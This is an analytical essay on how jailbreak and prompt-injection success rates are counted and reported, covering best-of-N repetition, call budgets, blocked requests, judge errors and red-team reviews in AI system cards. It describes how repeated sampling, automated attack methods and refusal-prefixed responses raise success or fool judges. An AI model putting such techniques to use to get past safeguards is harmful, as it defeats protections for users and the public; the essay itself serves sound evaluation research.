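Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives separate results for harmful and benign requests. Its summary reports "very low rates of over-refusal", but only for prompts about the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. The model could therefore have a very low over-refusal rate while its filters blocked almost every biology question.

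The card defines over-refusal as "refusing to respond to benign prompts". Under that definition, a harmless question that Opus 4.8 answers after a flag would not count, because the user gets a response. A biology teacher who paid for Fable 5 and kept getting Opus 4.8 would probably think it should count. A separate fallback rate for harmless requests would measure how often this happens.

What an over-refusal rate counts also depends on which version Anthropic tested. The company chose between them "depending on context", testing Mythos 5 to measure the underlying model and Fable 5 to measure what the public gets, and it labels each result. But the summary attributes the low over-refusal rates to "the model", which could mean either version. A rate for Mythos 5 excludes blocks by Fable 5's extra filters, which were not running, while a rate for Fable 5 could include them, depending on how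 the test scored a fallback.

The labels are easy to get wrong. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections about the model's abilities. Anyone who copied those results before then would have attributed the filtered version's scores to the unfiltered one.

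## What counts as one attempt

Like fallback rates, attack success rates depend on the unit counted. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published figures usually give the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeeded. If a tester tries a goal 50 times and only the last try works, the goal counts as one success out of one, and the 49 failures are left out of the rate.

Counting by model and counting by attempt can give very different success rates. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped analyse a public competition in which over 400 people tried to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model, a rate of 100% per model, but only about 3% of their more than 250,000 attempts worked.

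### How repetition raises the rate

Suppose each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, so K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.01 and the tester makes K = 392 tries at a goal, the probability of at least one success is about 0.98. A tester with 100 such goals could report a success rate of 98% even though about 38,800 of the 39,200 attempts would fail.

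| Chance per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |

The formula applies to one goal at a time. If the goals on a list differ in difficulty, using their average p gives too high a figure. For example, if attempts never succeed on half the goals and succeed 2% of the time on the other half, the average p is 1%. With that average, the formula predicts that the tester will have met 98% of the goals after 392 tries at each, but the actual share will be about 50%.

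A Gray Swan benchmark of attacks that use hidden instructions shows this effect. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded against that older Claude model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance and the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The actual figures are lower, probably because some cases were much harder than others.

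In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model these differences by fitting a curve to the goals' individual chances of success. In their model, the share of goals that still resist after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α. When many goals have a chance close to zero, α is small and the success rate climbs slowly. Using 100 tries per goal, they predicted the rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that, of two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, the one that was behind after one try was ahead after 15.

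A rate is hard to interpret if its unit is unclear. Gray Swan's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, mentioned earlier, was 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario. If that means at least one of the 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios, the chance of success per attempt was only about 0.6%, assuming equally hard scenarios. If it means 8.5% of individual attempts succeeded, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in about 74% of scenarios, on the same assumption.

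A good reason to count goals is that someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs them only once and can keep trying. CAISI also found that testing attacks over several attempts may give more realistic results. But with enough tries, the rate approaches 100% for almost any system that sometimes fails, so it no longer distinguishes a weak system from a fairly strong one. The single-try rate is also more relevant to someone who publishes a jailbreak for strangers to use once.

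Reporting the rate at several values of K avoids having to choose one. In a mid-2026 comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta by the technology news site VentureBeat, only Anthropic did this for hidden-instruction attacks. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

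### Best of 392 against a single try

The number 392 comes from a published comparison by Huang and colleagues that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. It tested two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model Meta released in 2023. Huang and colleagues' own method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 0.89, and an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, had 0.31, so they concluded that theirs was more effective.

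Huang and colleagues gave the two methods very different numbers of chances. Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. They tried 49 combinations of settings and collected eight responses with each, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge graded that one. The rival method adds a string of characters to the request and improves the string over 500 steps. For this method, they graded a single response at the end.

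The 0.89 is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 is a single-try rate. The scoring model could pick a failed response when a successful one existed, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that this lowered the rate only modestly. They suggest that a fairer test would also give the rival method 392 tries, using strings from different steps of its search. Generation Exploitation might still win, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

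Chouldechova and colleagues say that success rates can be meaningfully compared when they estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. A higher two-year survival rate under a new treatment than three-year survival rate under the old one doesn't show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. Similarly, a larger test would not have fixed the comparison of 0.89 with 0.31.

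They then repeated the experiment with 49 responses for each combination of settings. The single-try rate stayed near 0.2 under most settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the model's responses more random. An invented example with ten requests shows how this can happen. If the model always answers two and never the other eight, both rates are 20%. If it answers each request 20% of the time, the single-try rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is over 99.9%.

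Simply repeating a request can also work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 tries per goal. Their baseline, the original request with no jailbreak, got only one try and scored 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each, with a very high randomness setting, the baseline scored 0.83. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study scored 0.88, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

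The 0.83 and 0.88 come from different judges, so the small gap between them means little. The models are also old, so we can't infer from this result how often repetition would work on a current one. The result matters for measurement, because a jailbreak tried 50 times should be judged by whether it does better than 50 tries without a jailbreak.

Rates with the same label may measure different things. Chu and colleagues used "Top-1" for the success rate when the attacker can use a different jailbreak for each goal. Another well-known study used it for the success rate of the single best jailbreak across all goals. If one jailbreak works on half the goals and another works on the remaining half, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

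### Jailbreaks that have to work every time

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose the opposite rule, under which a jailbreak prompt counts as a success only if it works on all k tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the prompt meets this standard with probability p^k. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but a 0.1% chance of succeeding every time.

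They report that success rates can fall by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt has to succeed more than once. But their main test measured whether the judge was consistent, not whether the model would comply again. They asked the judge for up to ten verdicts and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful". This lowered the rates by 12 to 24 points, and the rate for one attack, PAIR, fell from 96% to 80%. The fall disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, so it came from inconsistent verdicts, which are a form of judge error.

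The 30-point figure seems to come from the other half of the study, which is better evidence about the jailbreaks themselves. In that half, the researchers sent each candidate prompt to the model repeatedly and kept it only if every response passed the judge. Under the ten-verdict rule, prompts that had passed ten tries scored 12 to 30 points higher than prompts that had passed one. The tests covered only freely downloadable models with fairly weak safety training, and according to one passage the evaluation set had only ten prompts, so the exact figures may not hold for commercial systems.

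The every-time rule can show whether a jailbreak is reliable, but it would be a poor measure of a product's safety, because a system that gave out weapon instructions on nine tries out of ten could have a jailbreak rate of 0%.

### Comparing attacks under a shared budget

Another response is to give every attack the same number of tries. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) set a budget of calls, where a call is one response from the model under test. They stop at the first success and report the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded within the budget.

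The number of calls allowed can change which attack looks better. He et al. tested two attacks, TAP and Best-of-N, on the small model Llama 3.1 8B with 200 harmful requests. TAP uses another language model to develop and discard variations of a prompt, while Best-of-N makes random changes to the text. With five calls, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of the requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, at 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%.

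They also publish the average number of calls per request, which brings the missing failures back into view. Since each request can have at most one success, dividing the success rate by the average number of calls gives the successes per call:

| Attack on Llama 3.1 8B | Requests met within 100 calls | Average calls per request | Successes per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 27.4 | 3.5% |
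| TAP | 91.5% | 16.2 | 5.6% |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 2.5 | about 40% |

Best-of-N and ReNeLLM are only three points apart when the unit is a request, but ReNeLLM succeeds about 11 times as often per call. The per-call comparison still leaves out some of ReNeLLM's failures. The attack uses another language model to rewrite the request up to ten times before each call, and discards rewrites that no longer seem harmful. The discarded rewrites never reach the model under test, so they don't count as calls. He and colleagues therefore record calls to the attacker's own model separately.

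A limit on the number of calls doesn't account for everything an attack requires. Calls vary in length and price, and people may take days to write a template that then needs only one call. He and colleagues also did not test attacks that take several messages, where a tester has to decide whether to count each message or the whole conversation as one attempt.

### Whether a blocked call uses up the budget

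He and colleagues count both refusals and blocked responses against the budget. But they count a call when the attack obtains a response from the model, so it's less clear whether a request counts if a filter stops it before it reaches the model. This probably mattered little in their main tests, because anyone can download four of the five models and run them without a filter.

Whether blocked calls count as attempts would matter a great deal for a filtered product. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of calls at random, the model gives a harmful answer to 5% of the rest, and the budget is 20 attempts per goal. If blocked calls count, each call has a 1% chance of success, and the attack meets 18% of its goals. If they don't, the attacker gets 20 responses from the model and meets 64%. That would take about 100 calls, so the second rate describes a much longer attack.

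Counting blocked calls is the better rule when measuring a product. He and colleagues chose calls as their unit partly because companies limit them, and because repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings or a suspended account. A block may therefore set the attacker back more than an ordinary refusal. In the same example, if the company closed an account after its fifth block, the attacker would meet only about 6% of the goals per account. Blocked calls should be excluded only when the question is how the model behaves once a request gets past the filter.

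The example treats blocks as independent, which is unrealistic if the attacker keeps sending the same text. A filter that always gives the same text the same score will keep blocking it, whereas a model may refuse once and answer on the next try. An attacker may therefore have to change the wording to get past an input filter.

Counting goals instead of attempts also reduces the effect of leaving out blocks. In the example, the filter blocks four-fifths of attempts, so the all-attempts rate is 1% and the generated-response rate is 5%. But over 20 tries, the filter blocks every try for only about 1% of goals, and leaving those goals out raises the share of goals met only from 18.2% to 18.4%.

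### Questions removed before the test

Testers sometimes remove items before the first attempt. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that look up documents before answering. The attack plants a document that makes the system refuse a harmless question, so a "success" means that a legitimate question goes unanswered.

Some questions went unanswered even without the attack, and Li and colleagues removed them. They report the results for GPT-5.2 with and without this step. They started with 200 questions from each of three sets, and other percentages in the paper show roughly how many they kept:

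| Question set | Questions kept | Success rate over all 200 | Success rate over kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 108 | 87.0% | 76.3% |
| MS-MARCO | 153 | 76.5% | 68.5% |
| HotpotQA | 65 | 98.5% | 94.5% |

The rates fall because a question that the system couldn't answer before the attack usually stays unanswered afterwards, and the unscreened rate counts it as a success for the attack. On NQ, the attack blocked about 82 of the 108 kept questions. Counting the other 92 as successes gives 174 out of 200, or 87%. Screening removed about two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions but lowered the rate by only four points, because the attack worked on nearly all the questions that remained.

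Removing these questions is right for measuring what the attack adds. But each model fails on different questions, so each model's rate has a different denominator. Only 200 of the 600 questions gave a usable result for all nine models in the study. Two models' screened rates can therefore differ partly because they are calculated from different questions.

Jailbreak tests have a similar problem with harmful requests the model answers without a jailbreak. Suppose a model answers 31 of 100 harmful requests as written, and a jailbreak raises this to 60, including the original 31. The success rate is 60% over all requests, but 29 out of 69, or 42%, over the requests the model had refused. The 42% is a better measure of the jailbreak, and the 60% of the risk from releasing the model.

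### Prompts that were never harmful

A success rate also rises if the list includes requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chu and colleagues used 160 prompts, in 16 categories, that supposedly violated AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In some categories, models answered 80 to 94% of the prompts without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that answering many of them would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading, so the high rates don't necessarily mean the models were very unsafe.

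Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks were most successful on prompts about political activities, with rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibited such uses. OpenAI's policy at the time banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular groups. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts in this category and judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be acceptable.

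Many of the borderline prompts began with "Can you", so a model could answer yes without producing anything forbidden. Others gave no details of the campaign. The one clear violation was a request for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated political messages. Llama 3 refused it in the sample responses that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed.

A model that refused only the clear violation would have a success rate of 90% on the full list, 87.5% without the two acceptable prompts, and 0% on the clear violation alone. Because seven of the ten prompts are borderline, the result depends mostly on how strictly the tester reads the policy. OpenAI has also revised that policy several times, so a list that matched it when the researchers wrote the prompts may not match it now.

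## Attempts dismissed after the response

An attempt can produce a full response and still not count as a success. The judge may decline to grade the response, or a reviewer may decide that it was useless to the attacker or that the rules allowed it. Suppose a judge flags 40 of 100 responses as harmful and a reviewer dismisses 30 of those. The success rate is 40% before review. After review, it is 10% if the dismissed attempts count as failures, or 14% (10 of 70) if the tester excludes them.

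### Judges that decline to grade

The judge in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* declined to grade 240 of the 8,003 responses it received. That is 3%, but enough to change most defences' success rates by several points. None of the 240 was a refusal by the model under test, and they were about as long as the graded responses.

The researchers published worst-case bounds for each defence, counting every ungraded response first as a failed attack and then as a success. They also had a second judge, from a different developer, grade all 240, and it called 167 of them successes. Each row below covers 300 attempts with the most successful attack:

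| Defence | Ungraded | All counted as failures | Second judge's verdicts | All counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 66% | 74% | 75% |
| Filter for unusual text | 33 | 66% | 74% | 77% |
| Voting over altered copies of the prompt | 25 | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| Separate guard model | 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The guard model had no ungraded responses because it blocked almost everything before it reached the judge. Counting ungraded responses as failed attacks would have made the undefended model look safer without changing the guard model's rate, so the guard would have seemed less useful than it was. Attacks succeeded about as often among the ungraded responses as among the rest, so leaving them out would have done little harm here and given the undefended model a rate of about 73%. But this could not have been known until the second judge graded them.

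The second judge's verdicts are also uncertain. One of the researchers read 197 of the ungraded responses without seeing any verdicts and agreed with the second judge on 151, or 77%.

A tester can also choose a judge that doesn't refuse. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used an "uncensored" model, which had been altered to rarely refuse harmful material. This is a sensible precaution, but the judge's verdicts can still be wrong.

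### Successes that are useless to the attacker

Many early studies counted any response that didn't refuse as a successful jailbreak. One reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and found that the responses were mostly empty or incoherent. They proposed a judge, StrongREJECT, that scores how useful a response would be to the attacker:

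score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge also rates how specific and how convincing the response is from 1 to 5, then rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. A response rated 2 for specific and 4 for convincing gets 0.25 and 0.75, which average to a score of 0.5. The average score across responses isn't a share of attempts, because an average of 0.5 could mean that half the responses were fully useful or that all of them were half useful.

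Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases scored responses 0.48 too high on average, while StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 too high. The phrase search also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. The researchers found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training often make the model less capable, so the attacks that most reliably prevented refusals could produce the least useful answers.

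Dismissing useless responses makes sense for measuring how much harm a product does today. It is less suitable for testing the model's training, because a model that tries to help with a weapon and gets the chemistry wrong has still failed to refuse. A more capable model with the same training might get it right. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people rate whether the model complied, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. StrongREJECT might give the same response a low score, though neither rating would be a mistake.

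### How judge errors change the rate

Recent studies seem to disagree about how good StrongREJECT is. Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, and StrongREJECT came second on both, agreeing with people on 89.5% and 93.0% of responses. The best judge, JADES, which grades the answer to each part of a request separately, reached 92.3% and 95.2%. (The researchers who built JADES also built one of the two sets, but it came first on the other set too.)

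Schwinn and colleagues had people check 6,642 responses that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful. The paper prints 78% beside that count, but it also describes more severe ratings as rarer, which supports the count.

Both results can be right, because a judge's errors matter more when few attacks work. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the success rate that a tester should expect to measure:

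expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If no attack works, a is 0 and the expected rate equals the FPR. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of failures would produce about 100 false alarms in 10,000 failed attempts. Some attacks that Schwinn and colleagues studied made up to 10,000 attempts per request. One of these, Best-of-N, looked like the strongest attack in one comparison but became the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

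The same judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, attacks truly succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each. The measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply that the judge recognises 90% of successes against the first system but also flags 30% of failures, while for the second system the shares are 76% and 16%:

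0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

A tester who knows both error rates can calculate a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which gives 0.5 for both systems. But the tester needs error rates for each system, and a single accuracy figure of 80% would hide the problem. Another research team, for example, noticed that their judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

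Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Four judges graded the same 596 responses, of which people considered about 45% harmful. The last column below is calculated from the published results:

| Judge | Flagged responses that were harmful | Harmful responses that it flagged | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
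| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so better judges would probably miss fewer harmful responses. Gao recommends publishing the measured rate next to one corrected for false alarms, found by multiplying the measured rate by the figure in the second column. This works well for the HarmBench classifier, whose 53% becomes 44%. It doesn't help Qwen2.5-7B, which mainly errs by missing harmful responses. Correcting for those misses would also require dividing by the figure in the third column.

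### Eleven candidate breaks of Claude Fable 5.1

A reviewer can also dismiss a response that was useful to the attacker, on the grounds that the company's policy allowed it. Anthropic reports such a case in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. It hired Trajectory Labs to test the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The testers spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to produce working exploits for publicly documented security flaws.

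Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks, cases in which the safeguards might have failed, across four tasks. A review of the transcripts dismissed all 11. In one, the model had found and fixed a flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other 10, the policy permitted each individual request. Six of those 10 sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four did so only with help from a second, less capable model.

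There is a good case for the ruling. Developers and defenders make the same kinds of request every day, and a filter that blocked them all would refuse many legitimate requests. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the harmful goal. Fable 5.1 never produced a complete exploit alone, and Anthropic expects less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, broadly agrees that a model used in this way loses most of its advantage.

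The objection to the ruling is that in four sessions the attacker ended up with a working exploit that Fable 5.1 had helped build. If each request is judged separately, such a session can never count as a break, however harmful the result. The card also presents Anthropic's claim about less capable models only as an expectation. To test it, the same testers would have to attempt the same tasks in the same time without Fable 5.1. If they still got four exploits, the ruling would look right.

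The ruling seems fair if the question is whether the safeguards enforced Anthropic's policy. But it is still unclear whether Fable 5.1 made the attackers more successful in those four sessions, so they are not equivalent to the six that produced nothing.

The result also looks very different depending on the unit:

| What counts as a break | Per request | Per hour of testing | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|
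| All 11 candidates | at most 0.17% | about one every 7 hours | 4 tasks out of an unstated total |
| The 4 sessions with a working exploit | at most 0.06% | about one every 18 hours | 1 to 4 tasks out of an unstated total |
| After review | 0% | none in 74 hours | none |

The per-request rate looks tiny partly because a session contains many requests but can yield only one break. The per-task rate could be alarming or reassuring depending on the total number of tasks, which the card's account of the test doesn't give. Four tasks out of eight would be 50%, and four out of 40 would be 10%. The hourly rate is probably the most useful for estimating an attacker's effort, although skilled testers may work faster than most attackers. Even if testers had found no breaks in 74 hours, the true rate could still be about one every 25 hours.

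A policy change can also change the count even if the model stays the same. Fable 5.1's safeguards let anyone use it to look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards restricted. The session in which the model found and fixed a flaw might have counted as a break under the older rules.

### Why readers need both counts

Another company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts against Fable 5.1 and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. After review, its result and Trajectory Labs' result are both zero. They differ only in the number of findings before review, which was zero for 10a Labs and 11 for Trajectory Labs.

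The card doesn't name the reviewers, but they applied Anthropic's policy to Anthropic's product. A company in that position can improve its record by dismissing more attempts, just as a prosecutor can by withdrawing weak cases. This matters even if the company is honest, because borderline cases are easy to resolve in one's own favour. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 11 and the reasons for dismissing them, since a reader who disagrees can recount.

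The card discloses less about severity. It reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, a rating that depends on how much the jailbreak helps, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could find it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could write the same sentence whatever it had found below the top level, and worries that the standard is "rather picky". A count of jailbreaks at each lower level would answer that objection.

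Publishing only the count before review would also mislead, because testers and automated judges report many successes that don't hold up. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an automated scorer flagged possible successes against three Claude models, and a panel of five AI judges, none made by Anthropic, reviewed them. A response counted as harmful only if at least four judges agreed. For one attack on Claude Opus 4.8, the panel kept only 15.5% of the flagged responses, which reduced the success rate from about 49% to 7.7%. For another attack, on Fable 5.1, it kept 93.8%.

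Franco also published the results for every possible voting rule. These are the success rates for the two attacks used on all three models:

| Judges who must agree | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

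Opus 4.8 looks slightly less safe than Fable 5.1 if the rule requires only one or two votes, and safer if it requires three or more. A report with only the four-vote result would not show this difference. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but it returned nothing to 44% of the attempts, and these rates count empty replies as failed attacks. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is also imperfect because Franco used a newer attacking model against it.

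The judges differed a lot in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of the flagged responses and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. A response that Gemini did not confirm needed confirmation from all four other judges, so replacing Gemini could change the results noticeably.

Reviews of this kind can only lower a success rate, because the reviewers never see the responses that the first judge labelled harmless. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, one researcher read some of these responses without knowing which defence had produced them. The sample deliberately included many difficult responses, and the judge had missed 31% of the sampled responses that the researcher considered successes. Using the researcher's labels raised the success rate by up to 6 percentage points, depending on the defence.

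Reviewers can also dismiss real successes. About a fifth of the successes that Franco sampled opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content, so someone who read only the first lines would have dismissed them. Gao found that adding a one-sentence refusal before harmful text reversed 39% to 88% of the correct verdicts by the three general-purpose judges. The added refusal also misled a human reader twice.

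ExploitGym, one of Anthropic's ability tests, asks a model to turn a known security flaw into a working exploit. A judge then dismisses exploits that relied on a different flaw, and Anthropic used the model being tested as that judge. ExploitGym's developers had checked this kind of judge against cases reviewed by experts, but some models may still apply the rule more strictly than others. Anthropic's card gives only the number of exploits that passed, so a reader can't tell how many each model dismissed.

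## What a comparable safety figure would have to report

Medical researchers and pollsters also lose cases between the start of a study and its result, and both professions have agreed on how to report the losses. Their rules mostly let researchers choose the denominator, but researchers who follow them publish enough for a reader to recalculate the result with a different one. People who test AI systems often don't publish enough for that.

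### Patients who drop out of a trial

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and then compare the groups. Some patients stop the treatment or lose contact before researchers can measure the result. Researchers report these losses under CONSORT, a guideline that many medical journals endorse. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, a 30-item checklist and a flow diagram.

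The diagram shows patients' progress through enrolment, assignment, follow-up and analysis. For each treatment, researchers report how many patients they assigned to it, how many received it as intended, and how many they analysed for the main outcome. They also report how many patients they lost or excluded after assignment, and why. The 2025 checklist has new items on who is in each analysis and how the researchers handled missing data.

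The choice of which patients to count can change which treatment looks better. Suppose researchers give a drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. Side effects lead 30 patients to stop taking the drug, and none of them recover. Of the 70 who finish the course, 50 recover. Everyone on the placebo finishes, and 55 recover.

| Patients in the denominator | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the treatment | 50 of 100 (50%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
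| Only those who finished it | 50 of 70 (71%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

Statisticians call the first row an intention-to-treat analysis and the second a per-protocol analysis. They usually prefer the first for judging whether a treatment works, because chance made the two groups similar at the start and dropouts make them different. The 70 patients who finished may have been healthier from the start than the 30 who stopped. The per-protocol analysis is still useful for learning what the drug does for people who can tolerate it, but that comparison no longer has the benefit of random assignment.

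The all-attempts rate resembles the intention-to-treat analysis in a clinical trial, and the generated-response rate resembles the per-protocol analysis. AI testers can send the same requests to both systems, while doctors running a trial have to rely on random assignment to make the groups similar. Testers lose that advantage if they exclude blocked requests, because each system's filter blocks different ones and the remaining requests no longer match.

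CONSORT covers only how to report a trial, and Hopewell and colleagues point out that it contains no recommendations on how to design, conduct or analyse one. The researchers in the example could make 71% their main result and still follow the guideline, as long as they also reported the 30 patients who stopped.

A review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, found that journals that endorsed the CONSORT guideline had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items. Endorsement may not be the cause, since careful journals may be more likely to endorse a guideline. The guideline also depends on editors who can send a paper back. AI companies publish their own system cards, so a similar guideline would need someone else to enforce it.

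### Numbered response rates in surveys

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, has dealt with a problem even closer to this one. Survey researchers used to classify unanswered calls, refusals and half-finished interviews however they liked. *Standard Definitions* (AAPOR, 2023) reports that the association's committees reviewed more than two dozen classification schemes and found no two exactly alike.

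AAPOR published its own scheme in 1998 and has revised it many times. It assigns every case to exactly one of four classes: an interview, an eligible person who gave no interview, a case of unknown eligibility, or an ineligible case. A phone number that nobody answers belongs in the third class because it might not reach a household.

AAPOR then defines six response rates. They differ in whether partial interviews count as responses, and in how many of the unknown cases go into the denominator. The fourth, for example, is:

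Response Rate 4 = (I + P) / (I + P + R + NC + O + e × U)

I and P are complete and partial interviews, R is refusals and interviews the respondent broke off, NC is people the survey never reached, and O is other eligible people without an interview. U is the number of cases whose eligibility is unknown, and e is the share of them that the researchers estimate were eligible.

Suppose a survey of 1,000 phone numbers produces 400 complete interviews, 50 partial ones, 250 refusals, 100 people never reached and 200 cases where eligibility is unknown. The researchers estimate that half of those 200 were eligible.

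| Rate | Partial interviews count as responses | Unknown cases in the denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response Rate 1 | No | 200 | 40.0% |
| Response Rate 2 | Yes | 200 | 45.0% |
| Response Rate 3 | No | 100 | 44.4% |
| Response Rate 4 | Yes | 100 | 50.0% |
| Response Rate 5 | No | 0 | 50.0% |
| Response Rate 6 | Yes | 0 | 56.3% |

The survey's refusal rate likewise ranges from 25.0% to 31.3%, depending on how the unknown cases are counted. Because two surveys that each reported 50% could have used different definitions, AAPOR doesn't accept a report that "the response rate is X". Researchers must name the rate, as in "Response Rate 2 was X", and prepare a table of how every case ended.

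Researchers still choose which rate to report. They also choose the cutoff between a partial and a complete interview, but must set it before collecting data. The easiest choice to cheat on is e, the estimated share of cases with unknown eligibility that are actually eligible. AAPOR requires researchers to explain the basis for this estimate and forbids them to choose a value to boost the response rate. They can leave out all the unknown cases only if they have good reason to think none were eligible.

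Two smaller AAPOR rules would also help AI testers. The first requires researchers to report when they replace one sampled case with another. A tester who swaps a blocked request for a new one that gets through makes the same kind of substitution, which removes the block from the count. The second covers cases with several contacts. A refusal followed by unanswered calls generally stays a refusal, unless the person later gives an interview or turns out to be ineligible. Testers who rerun attempts need a similar rule, for instance that a rerun can replace a server error but not a block.

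AAPOR doesn't allow the term "response rate" for surveys of volunteers recruited online, because a high rate in such a survey, unlike one in a random sample, doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk of bias. Jailbreak tests are more like these surveys than like random samples, since there is no list of all the attacks that people will try. Better reporting can make two tests comparable, but it can't make either one a forecast of how often real attackers will succeed.

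Pollsters took decades to agree. According to AAPOR's *2025 Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025), much of the debate was about taking control away from researchers. AI companies may well raise the same concern, but a rule that only requires them to name their rate and publish the counts would take away fairly little control.

### What AI guidance asks for

Official guidance on testing AI systems mostly covers their abilities. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

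Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to consider reporting results for each test item as well as totals. The draft also treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and the Princeton researchers want NIST to make it a prerequisite for safety evaluations. With results for each item, a reader could recalculate a jailbreak rate using either denominator, but only if the tester recorded how each attempt ended instead of scoring both blocks and refusals as 0.

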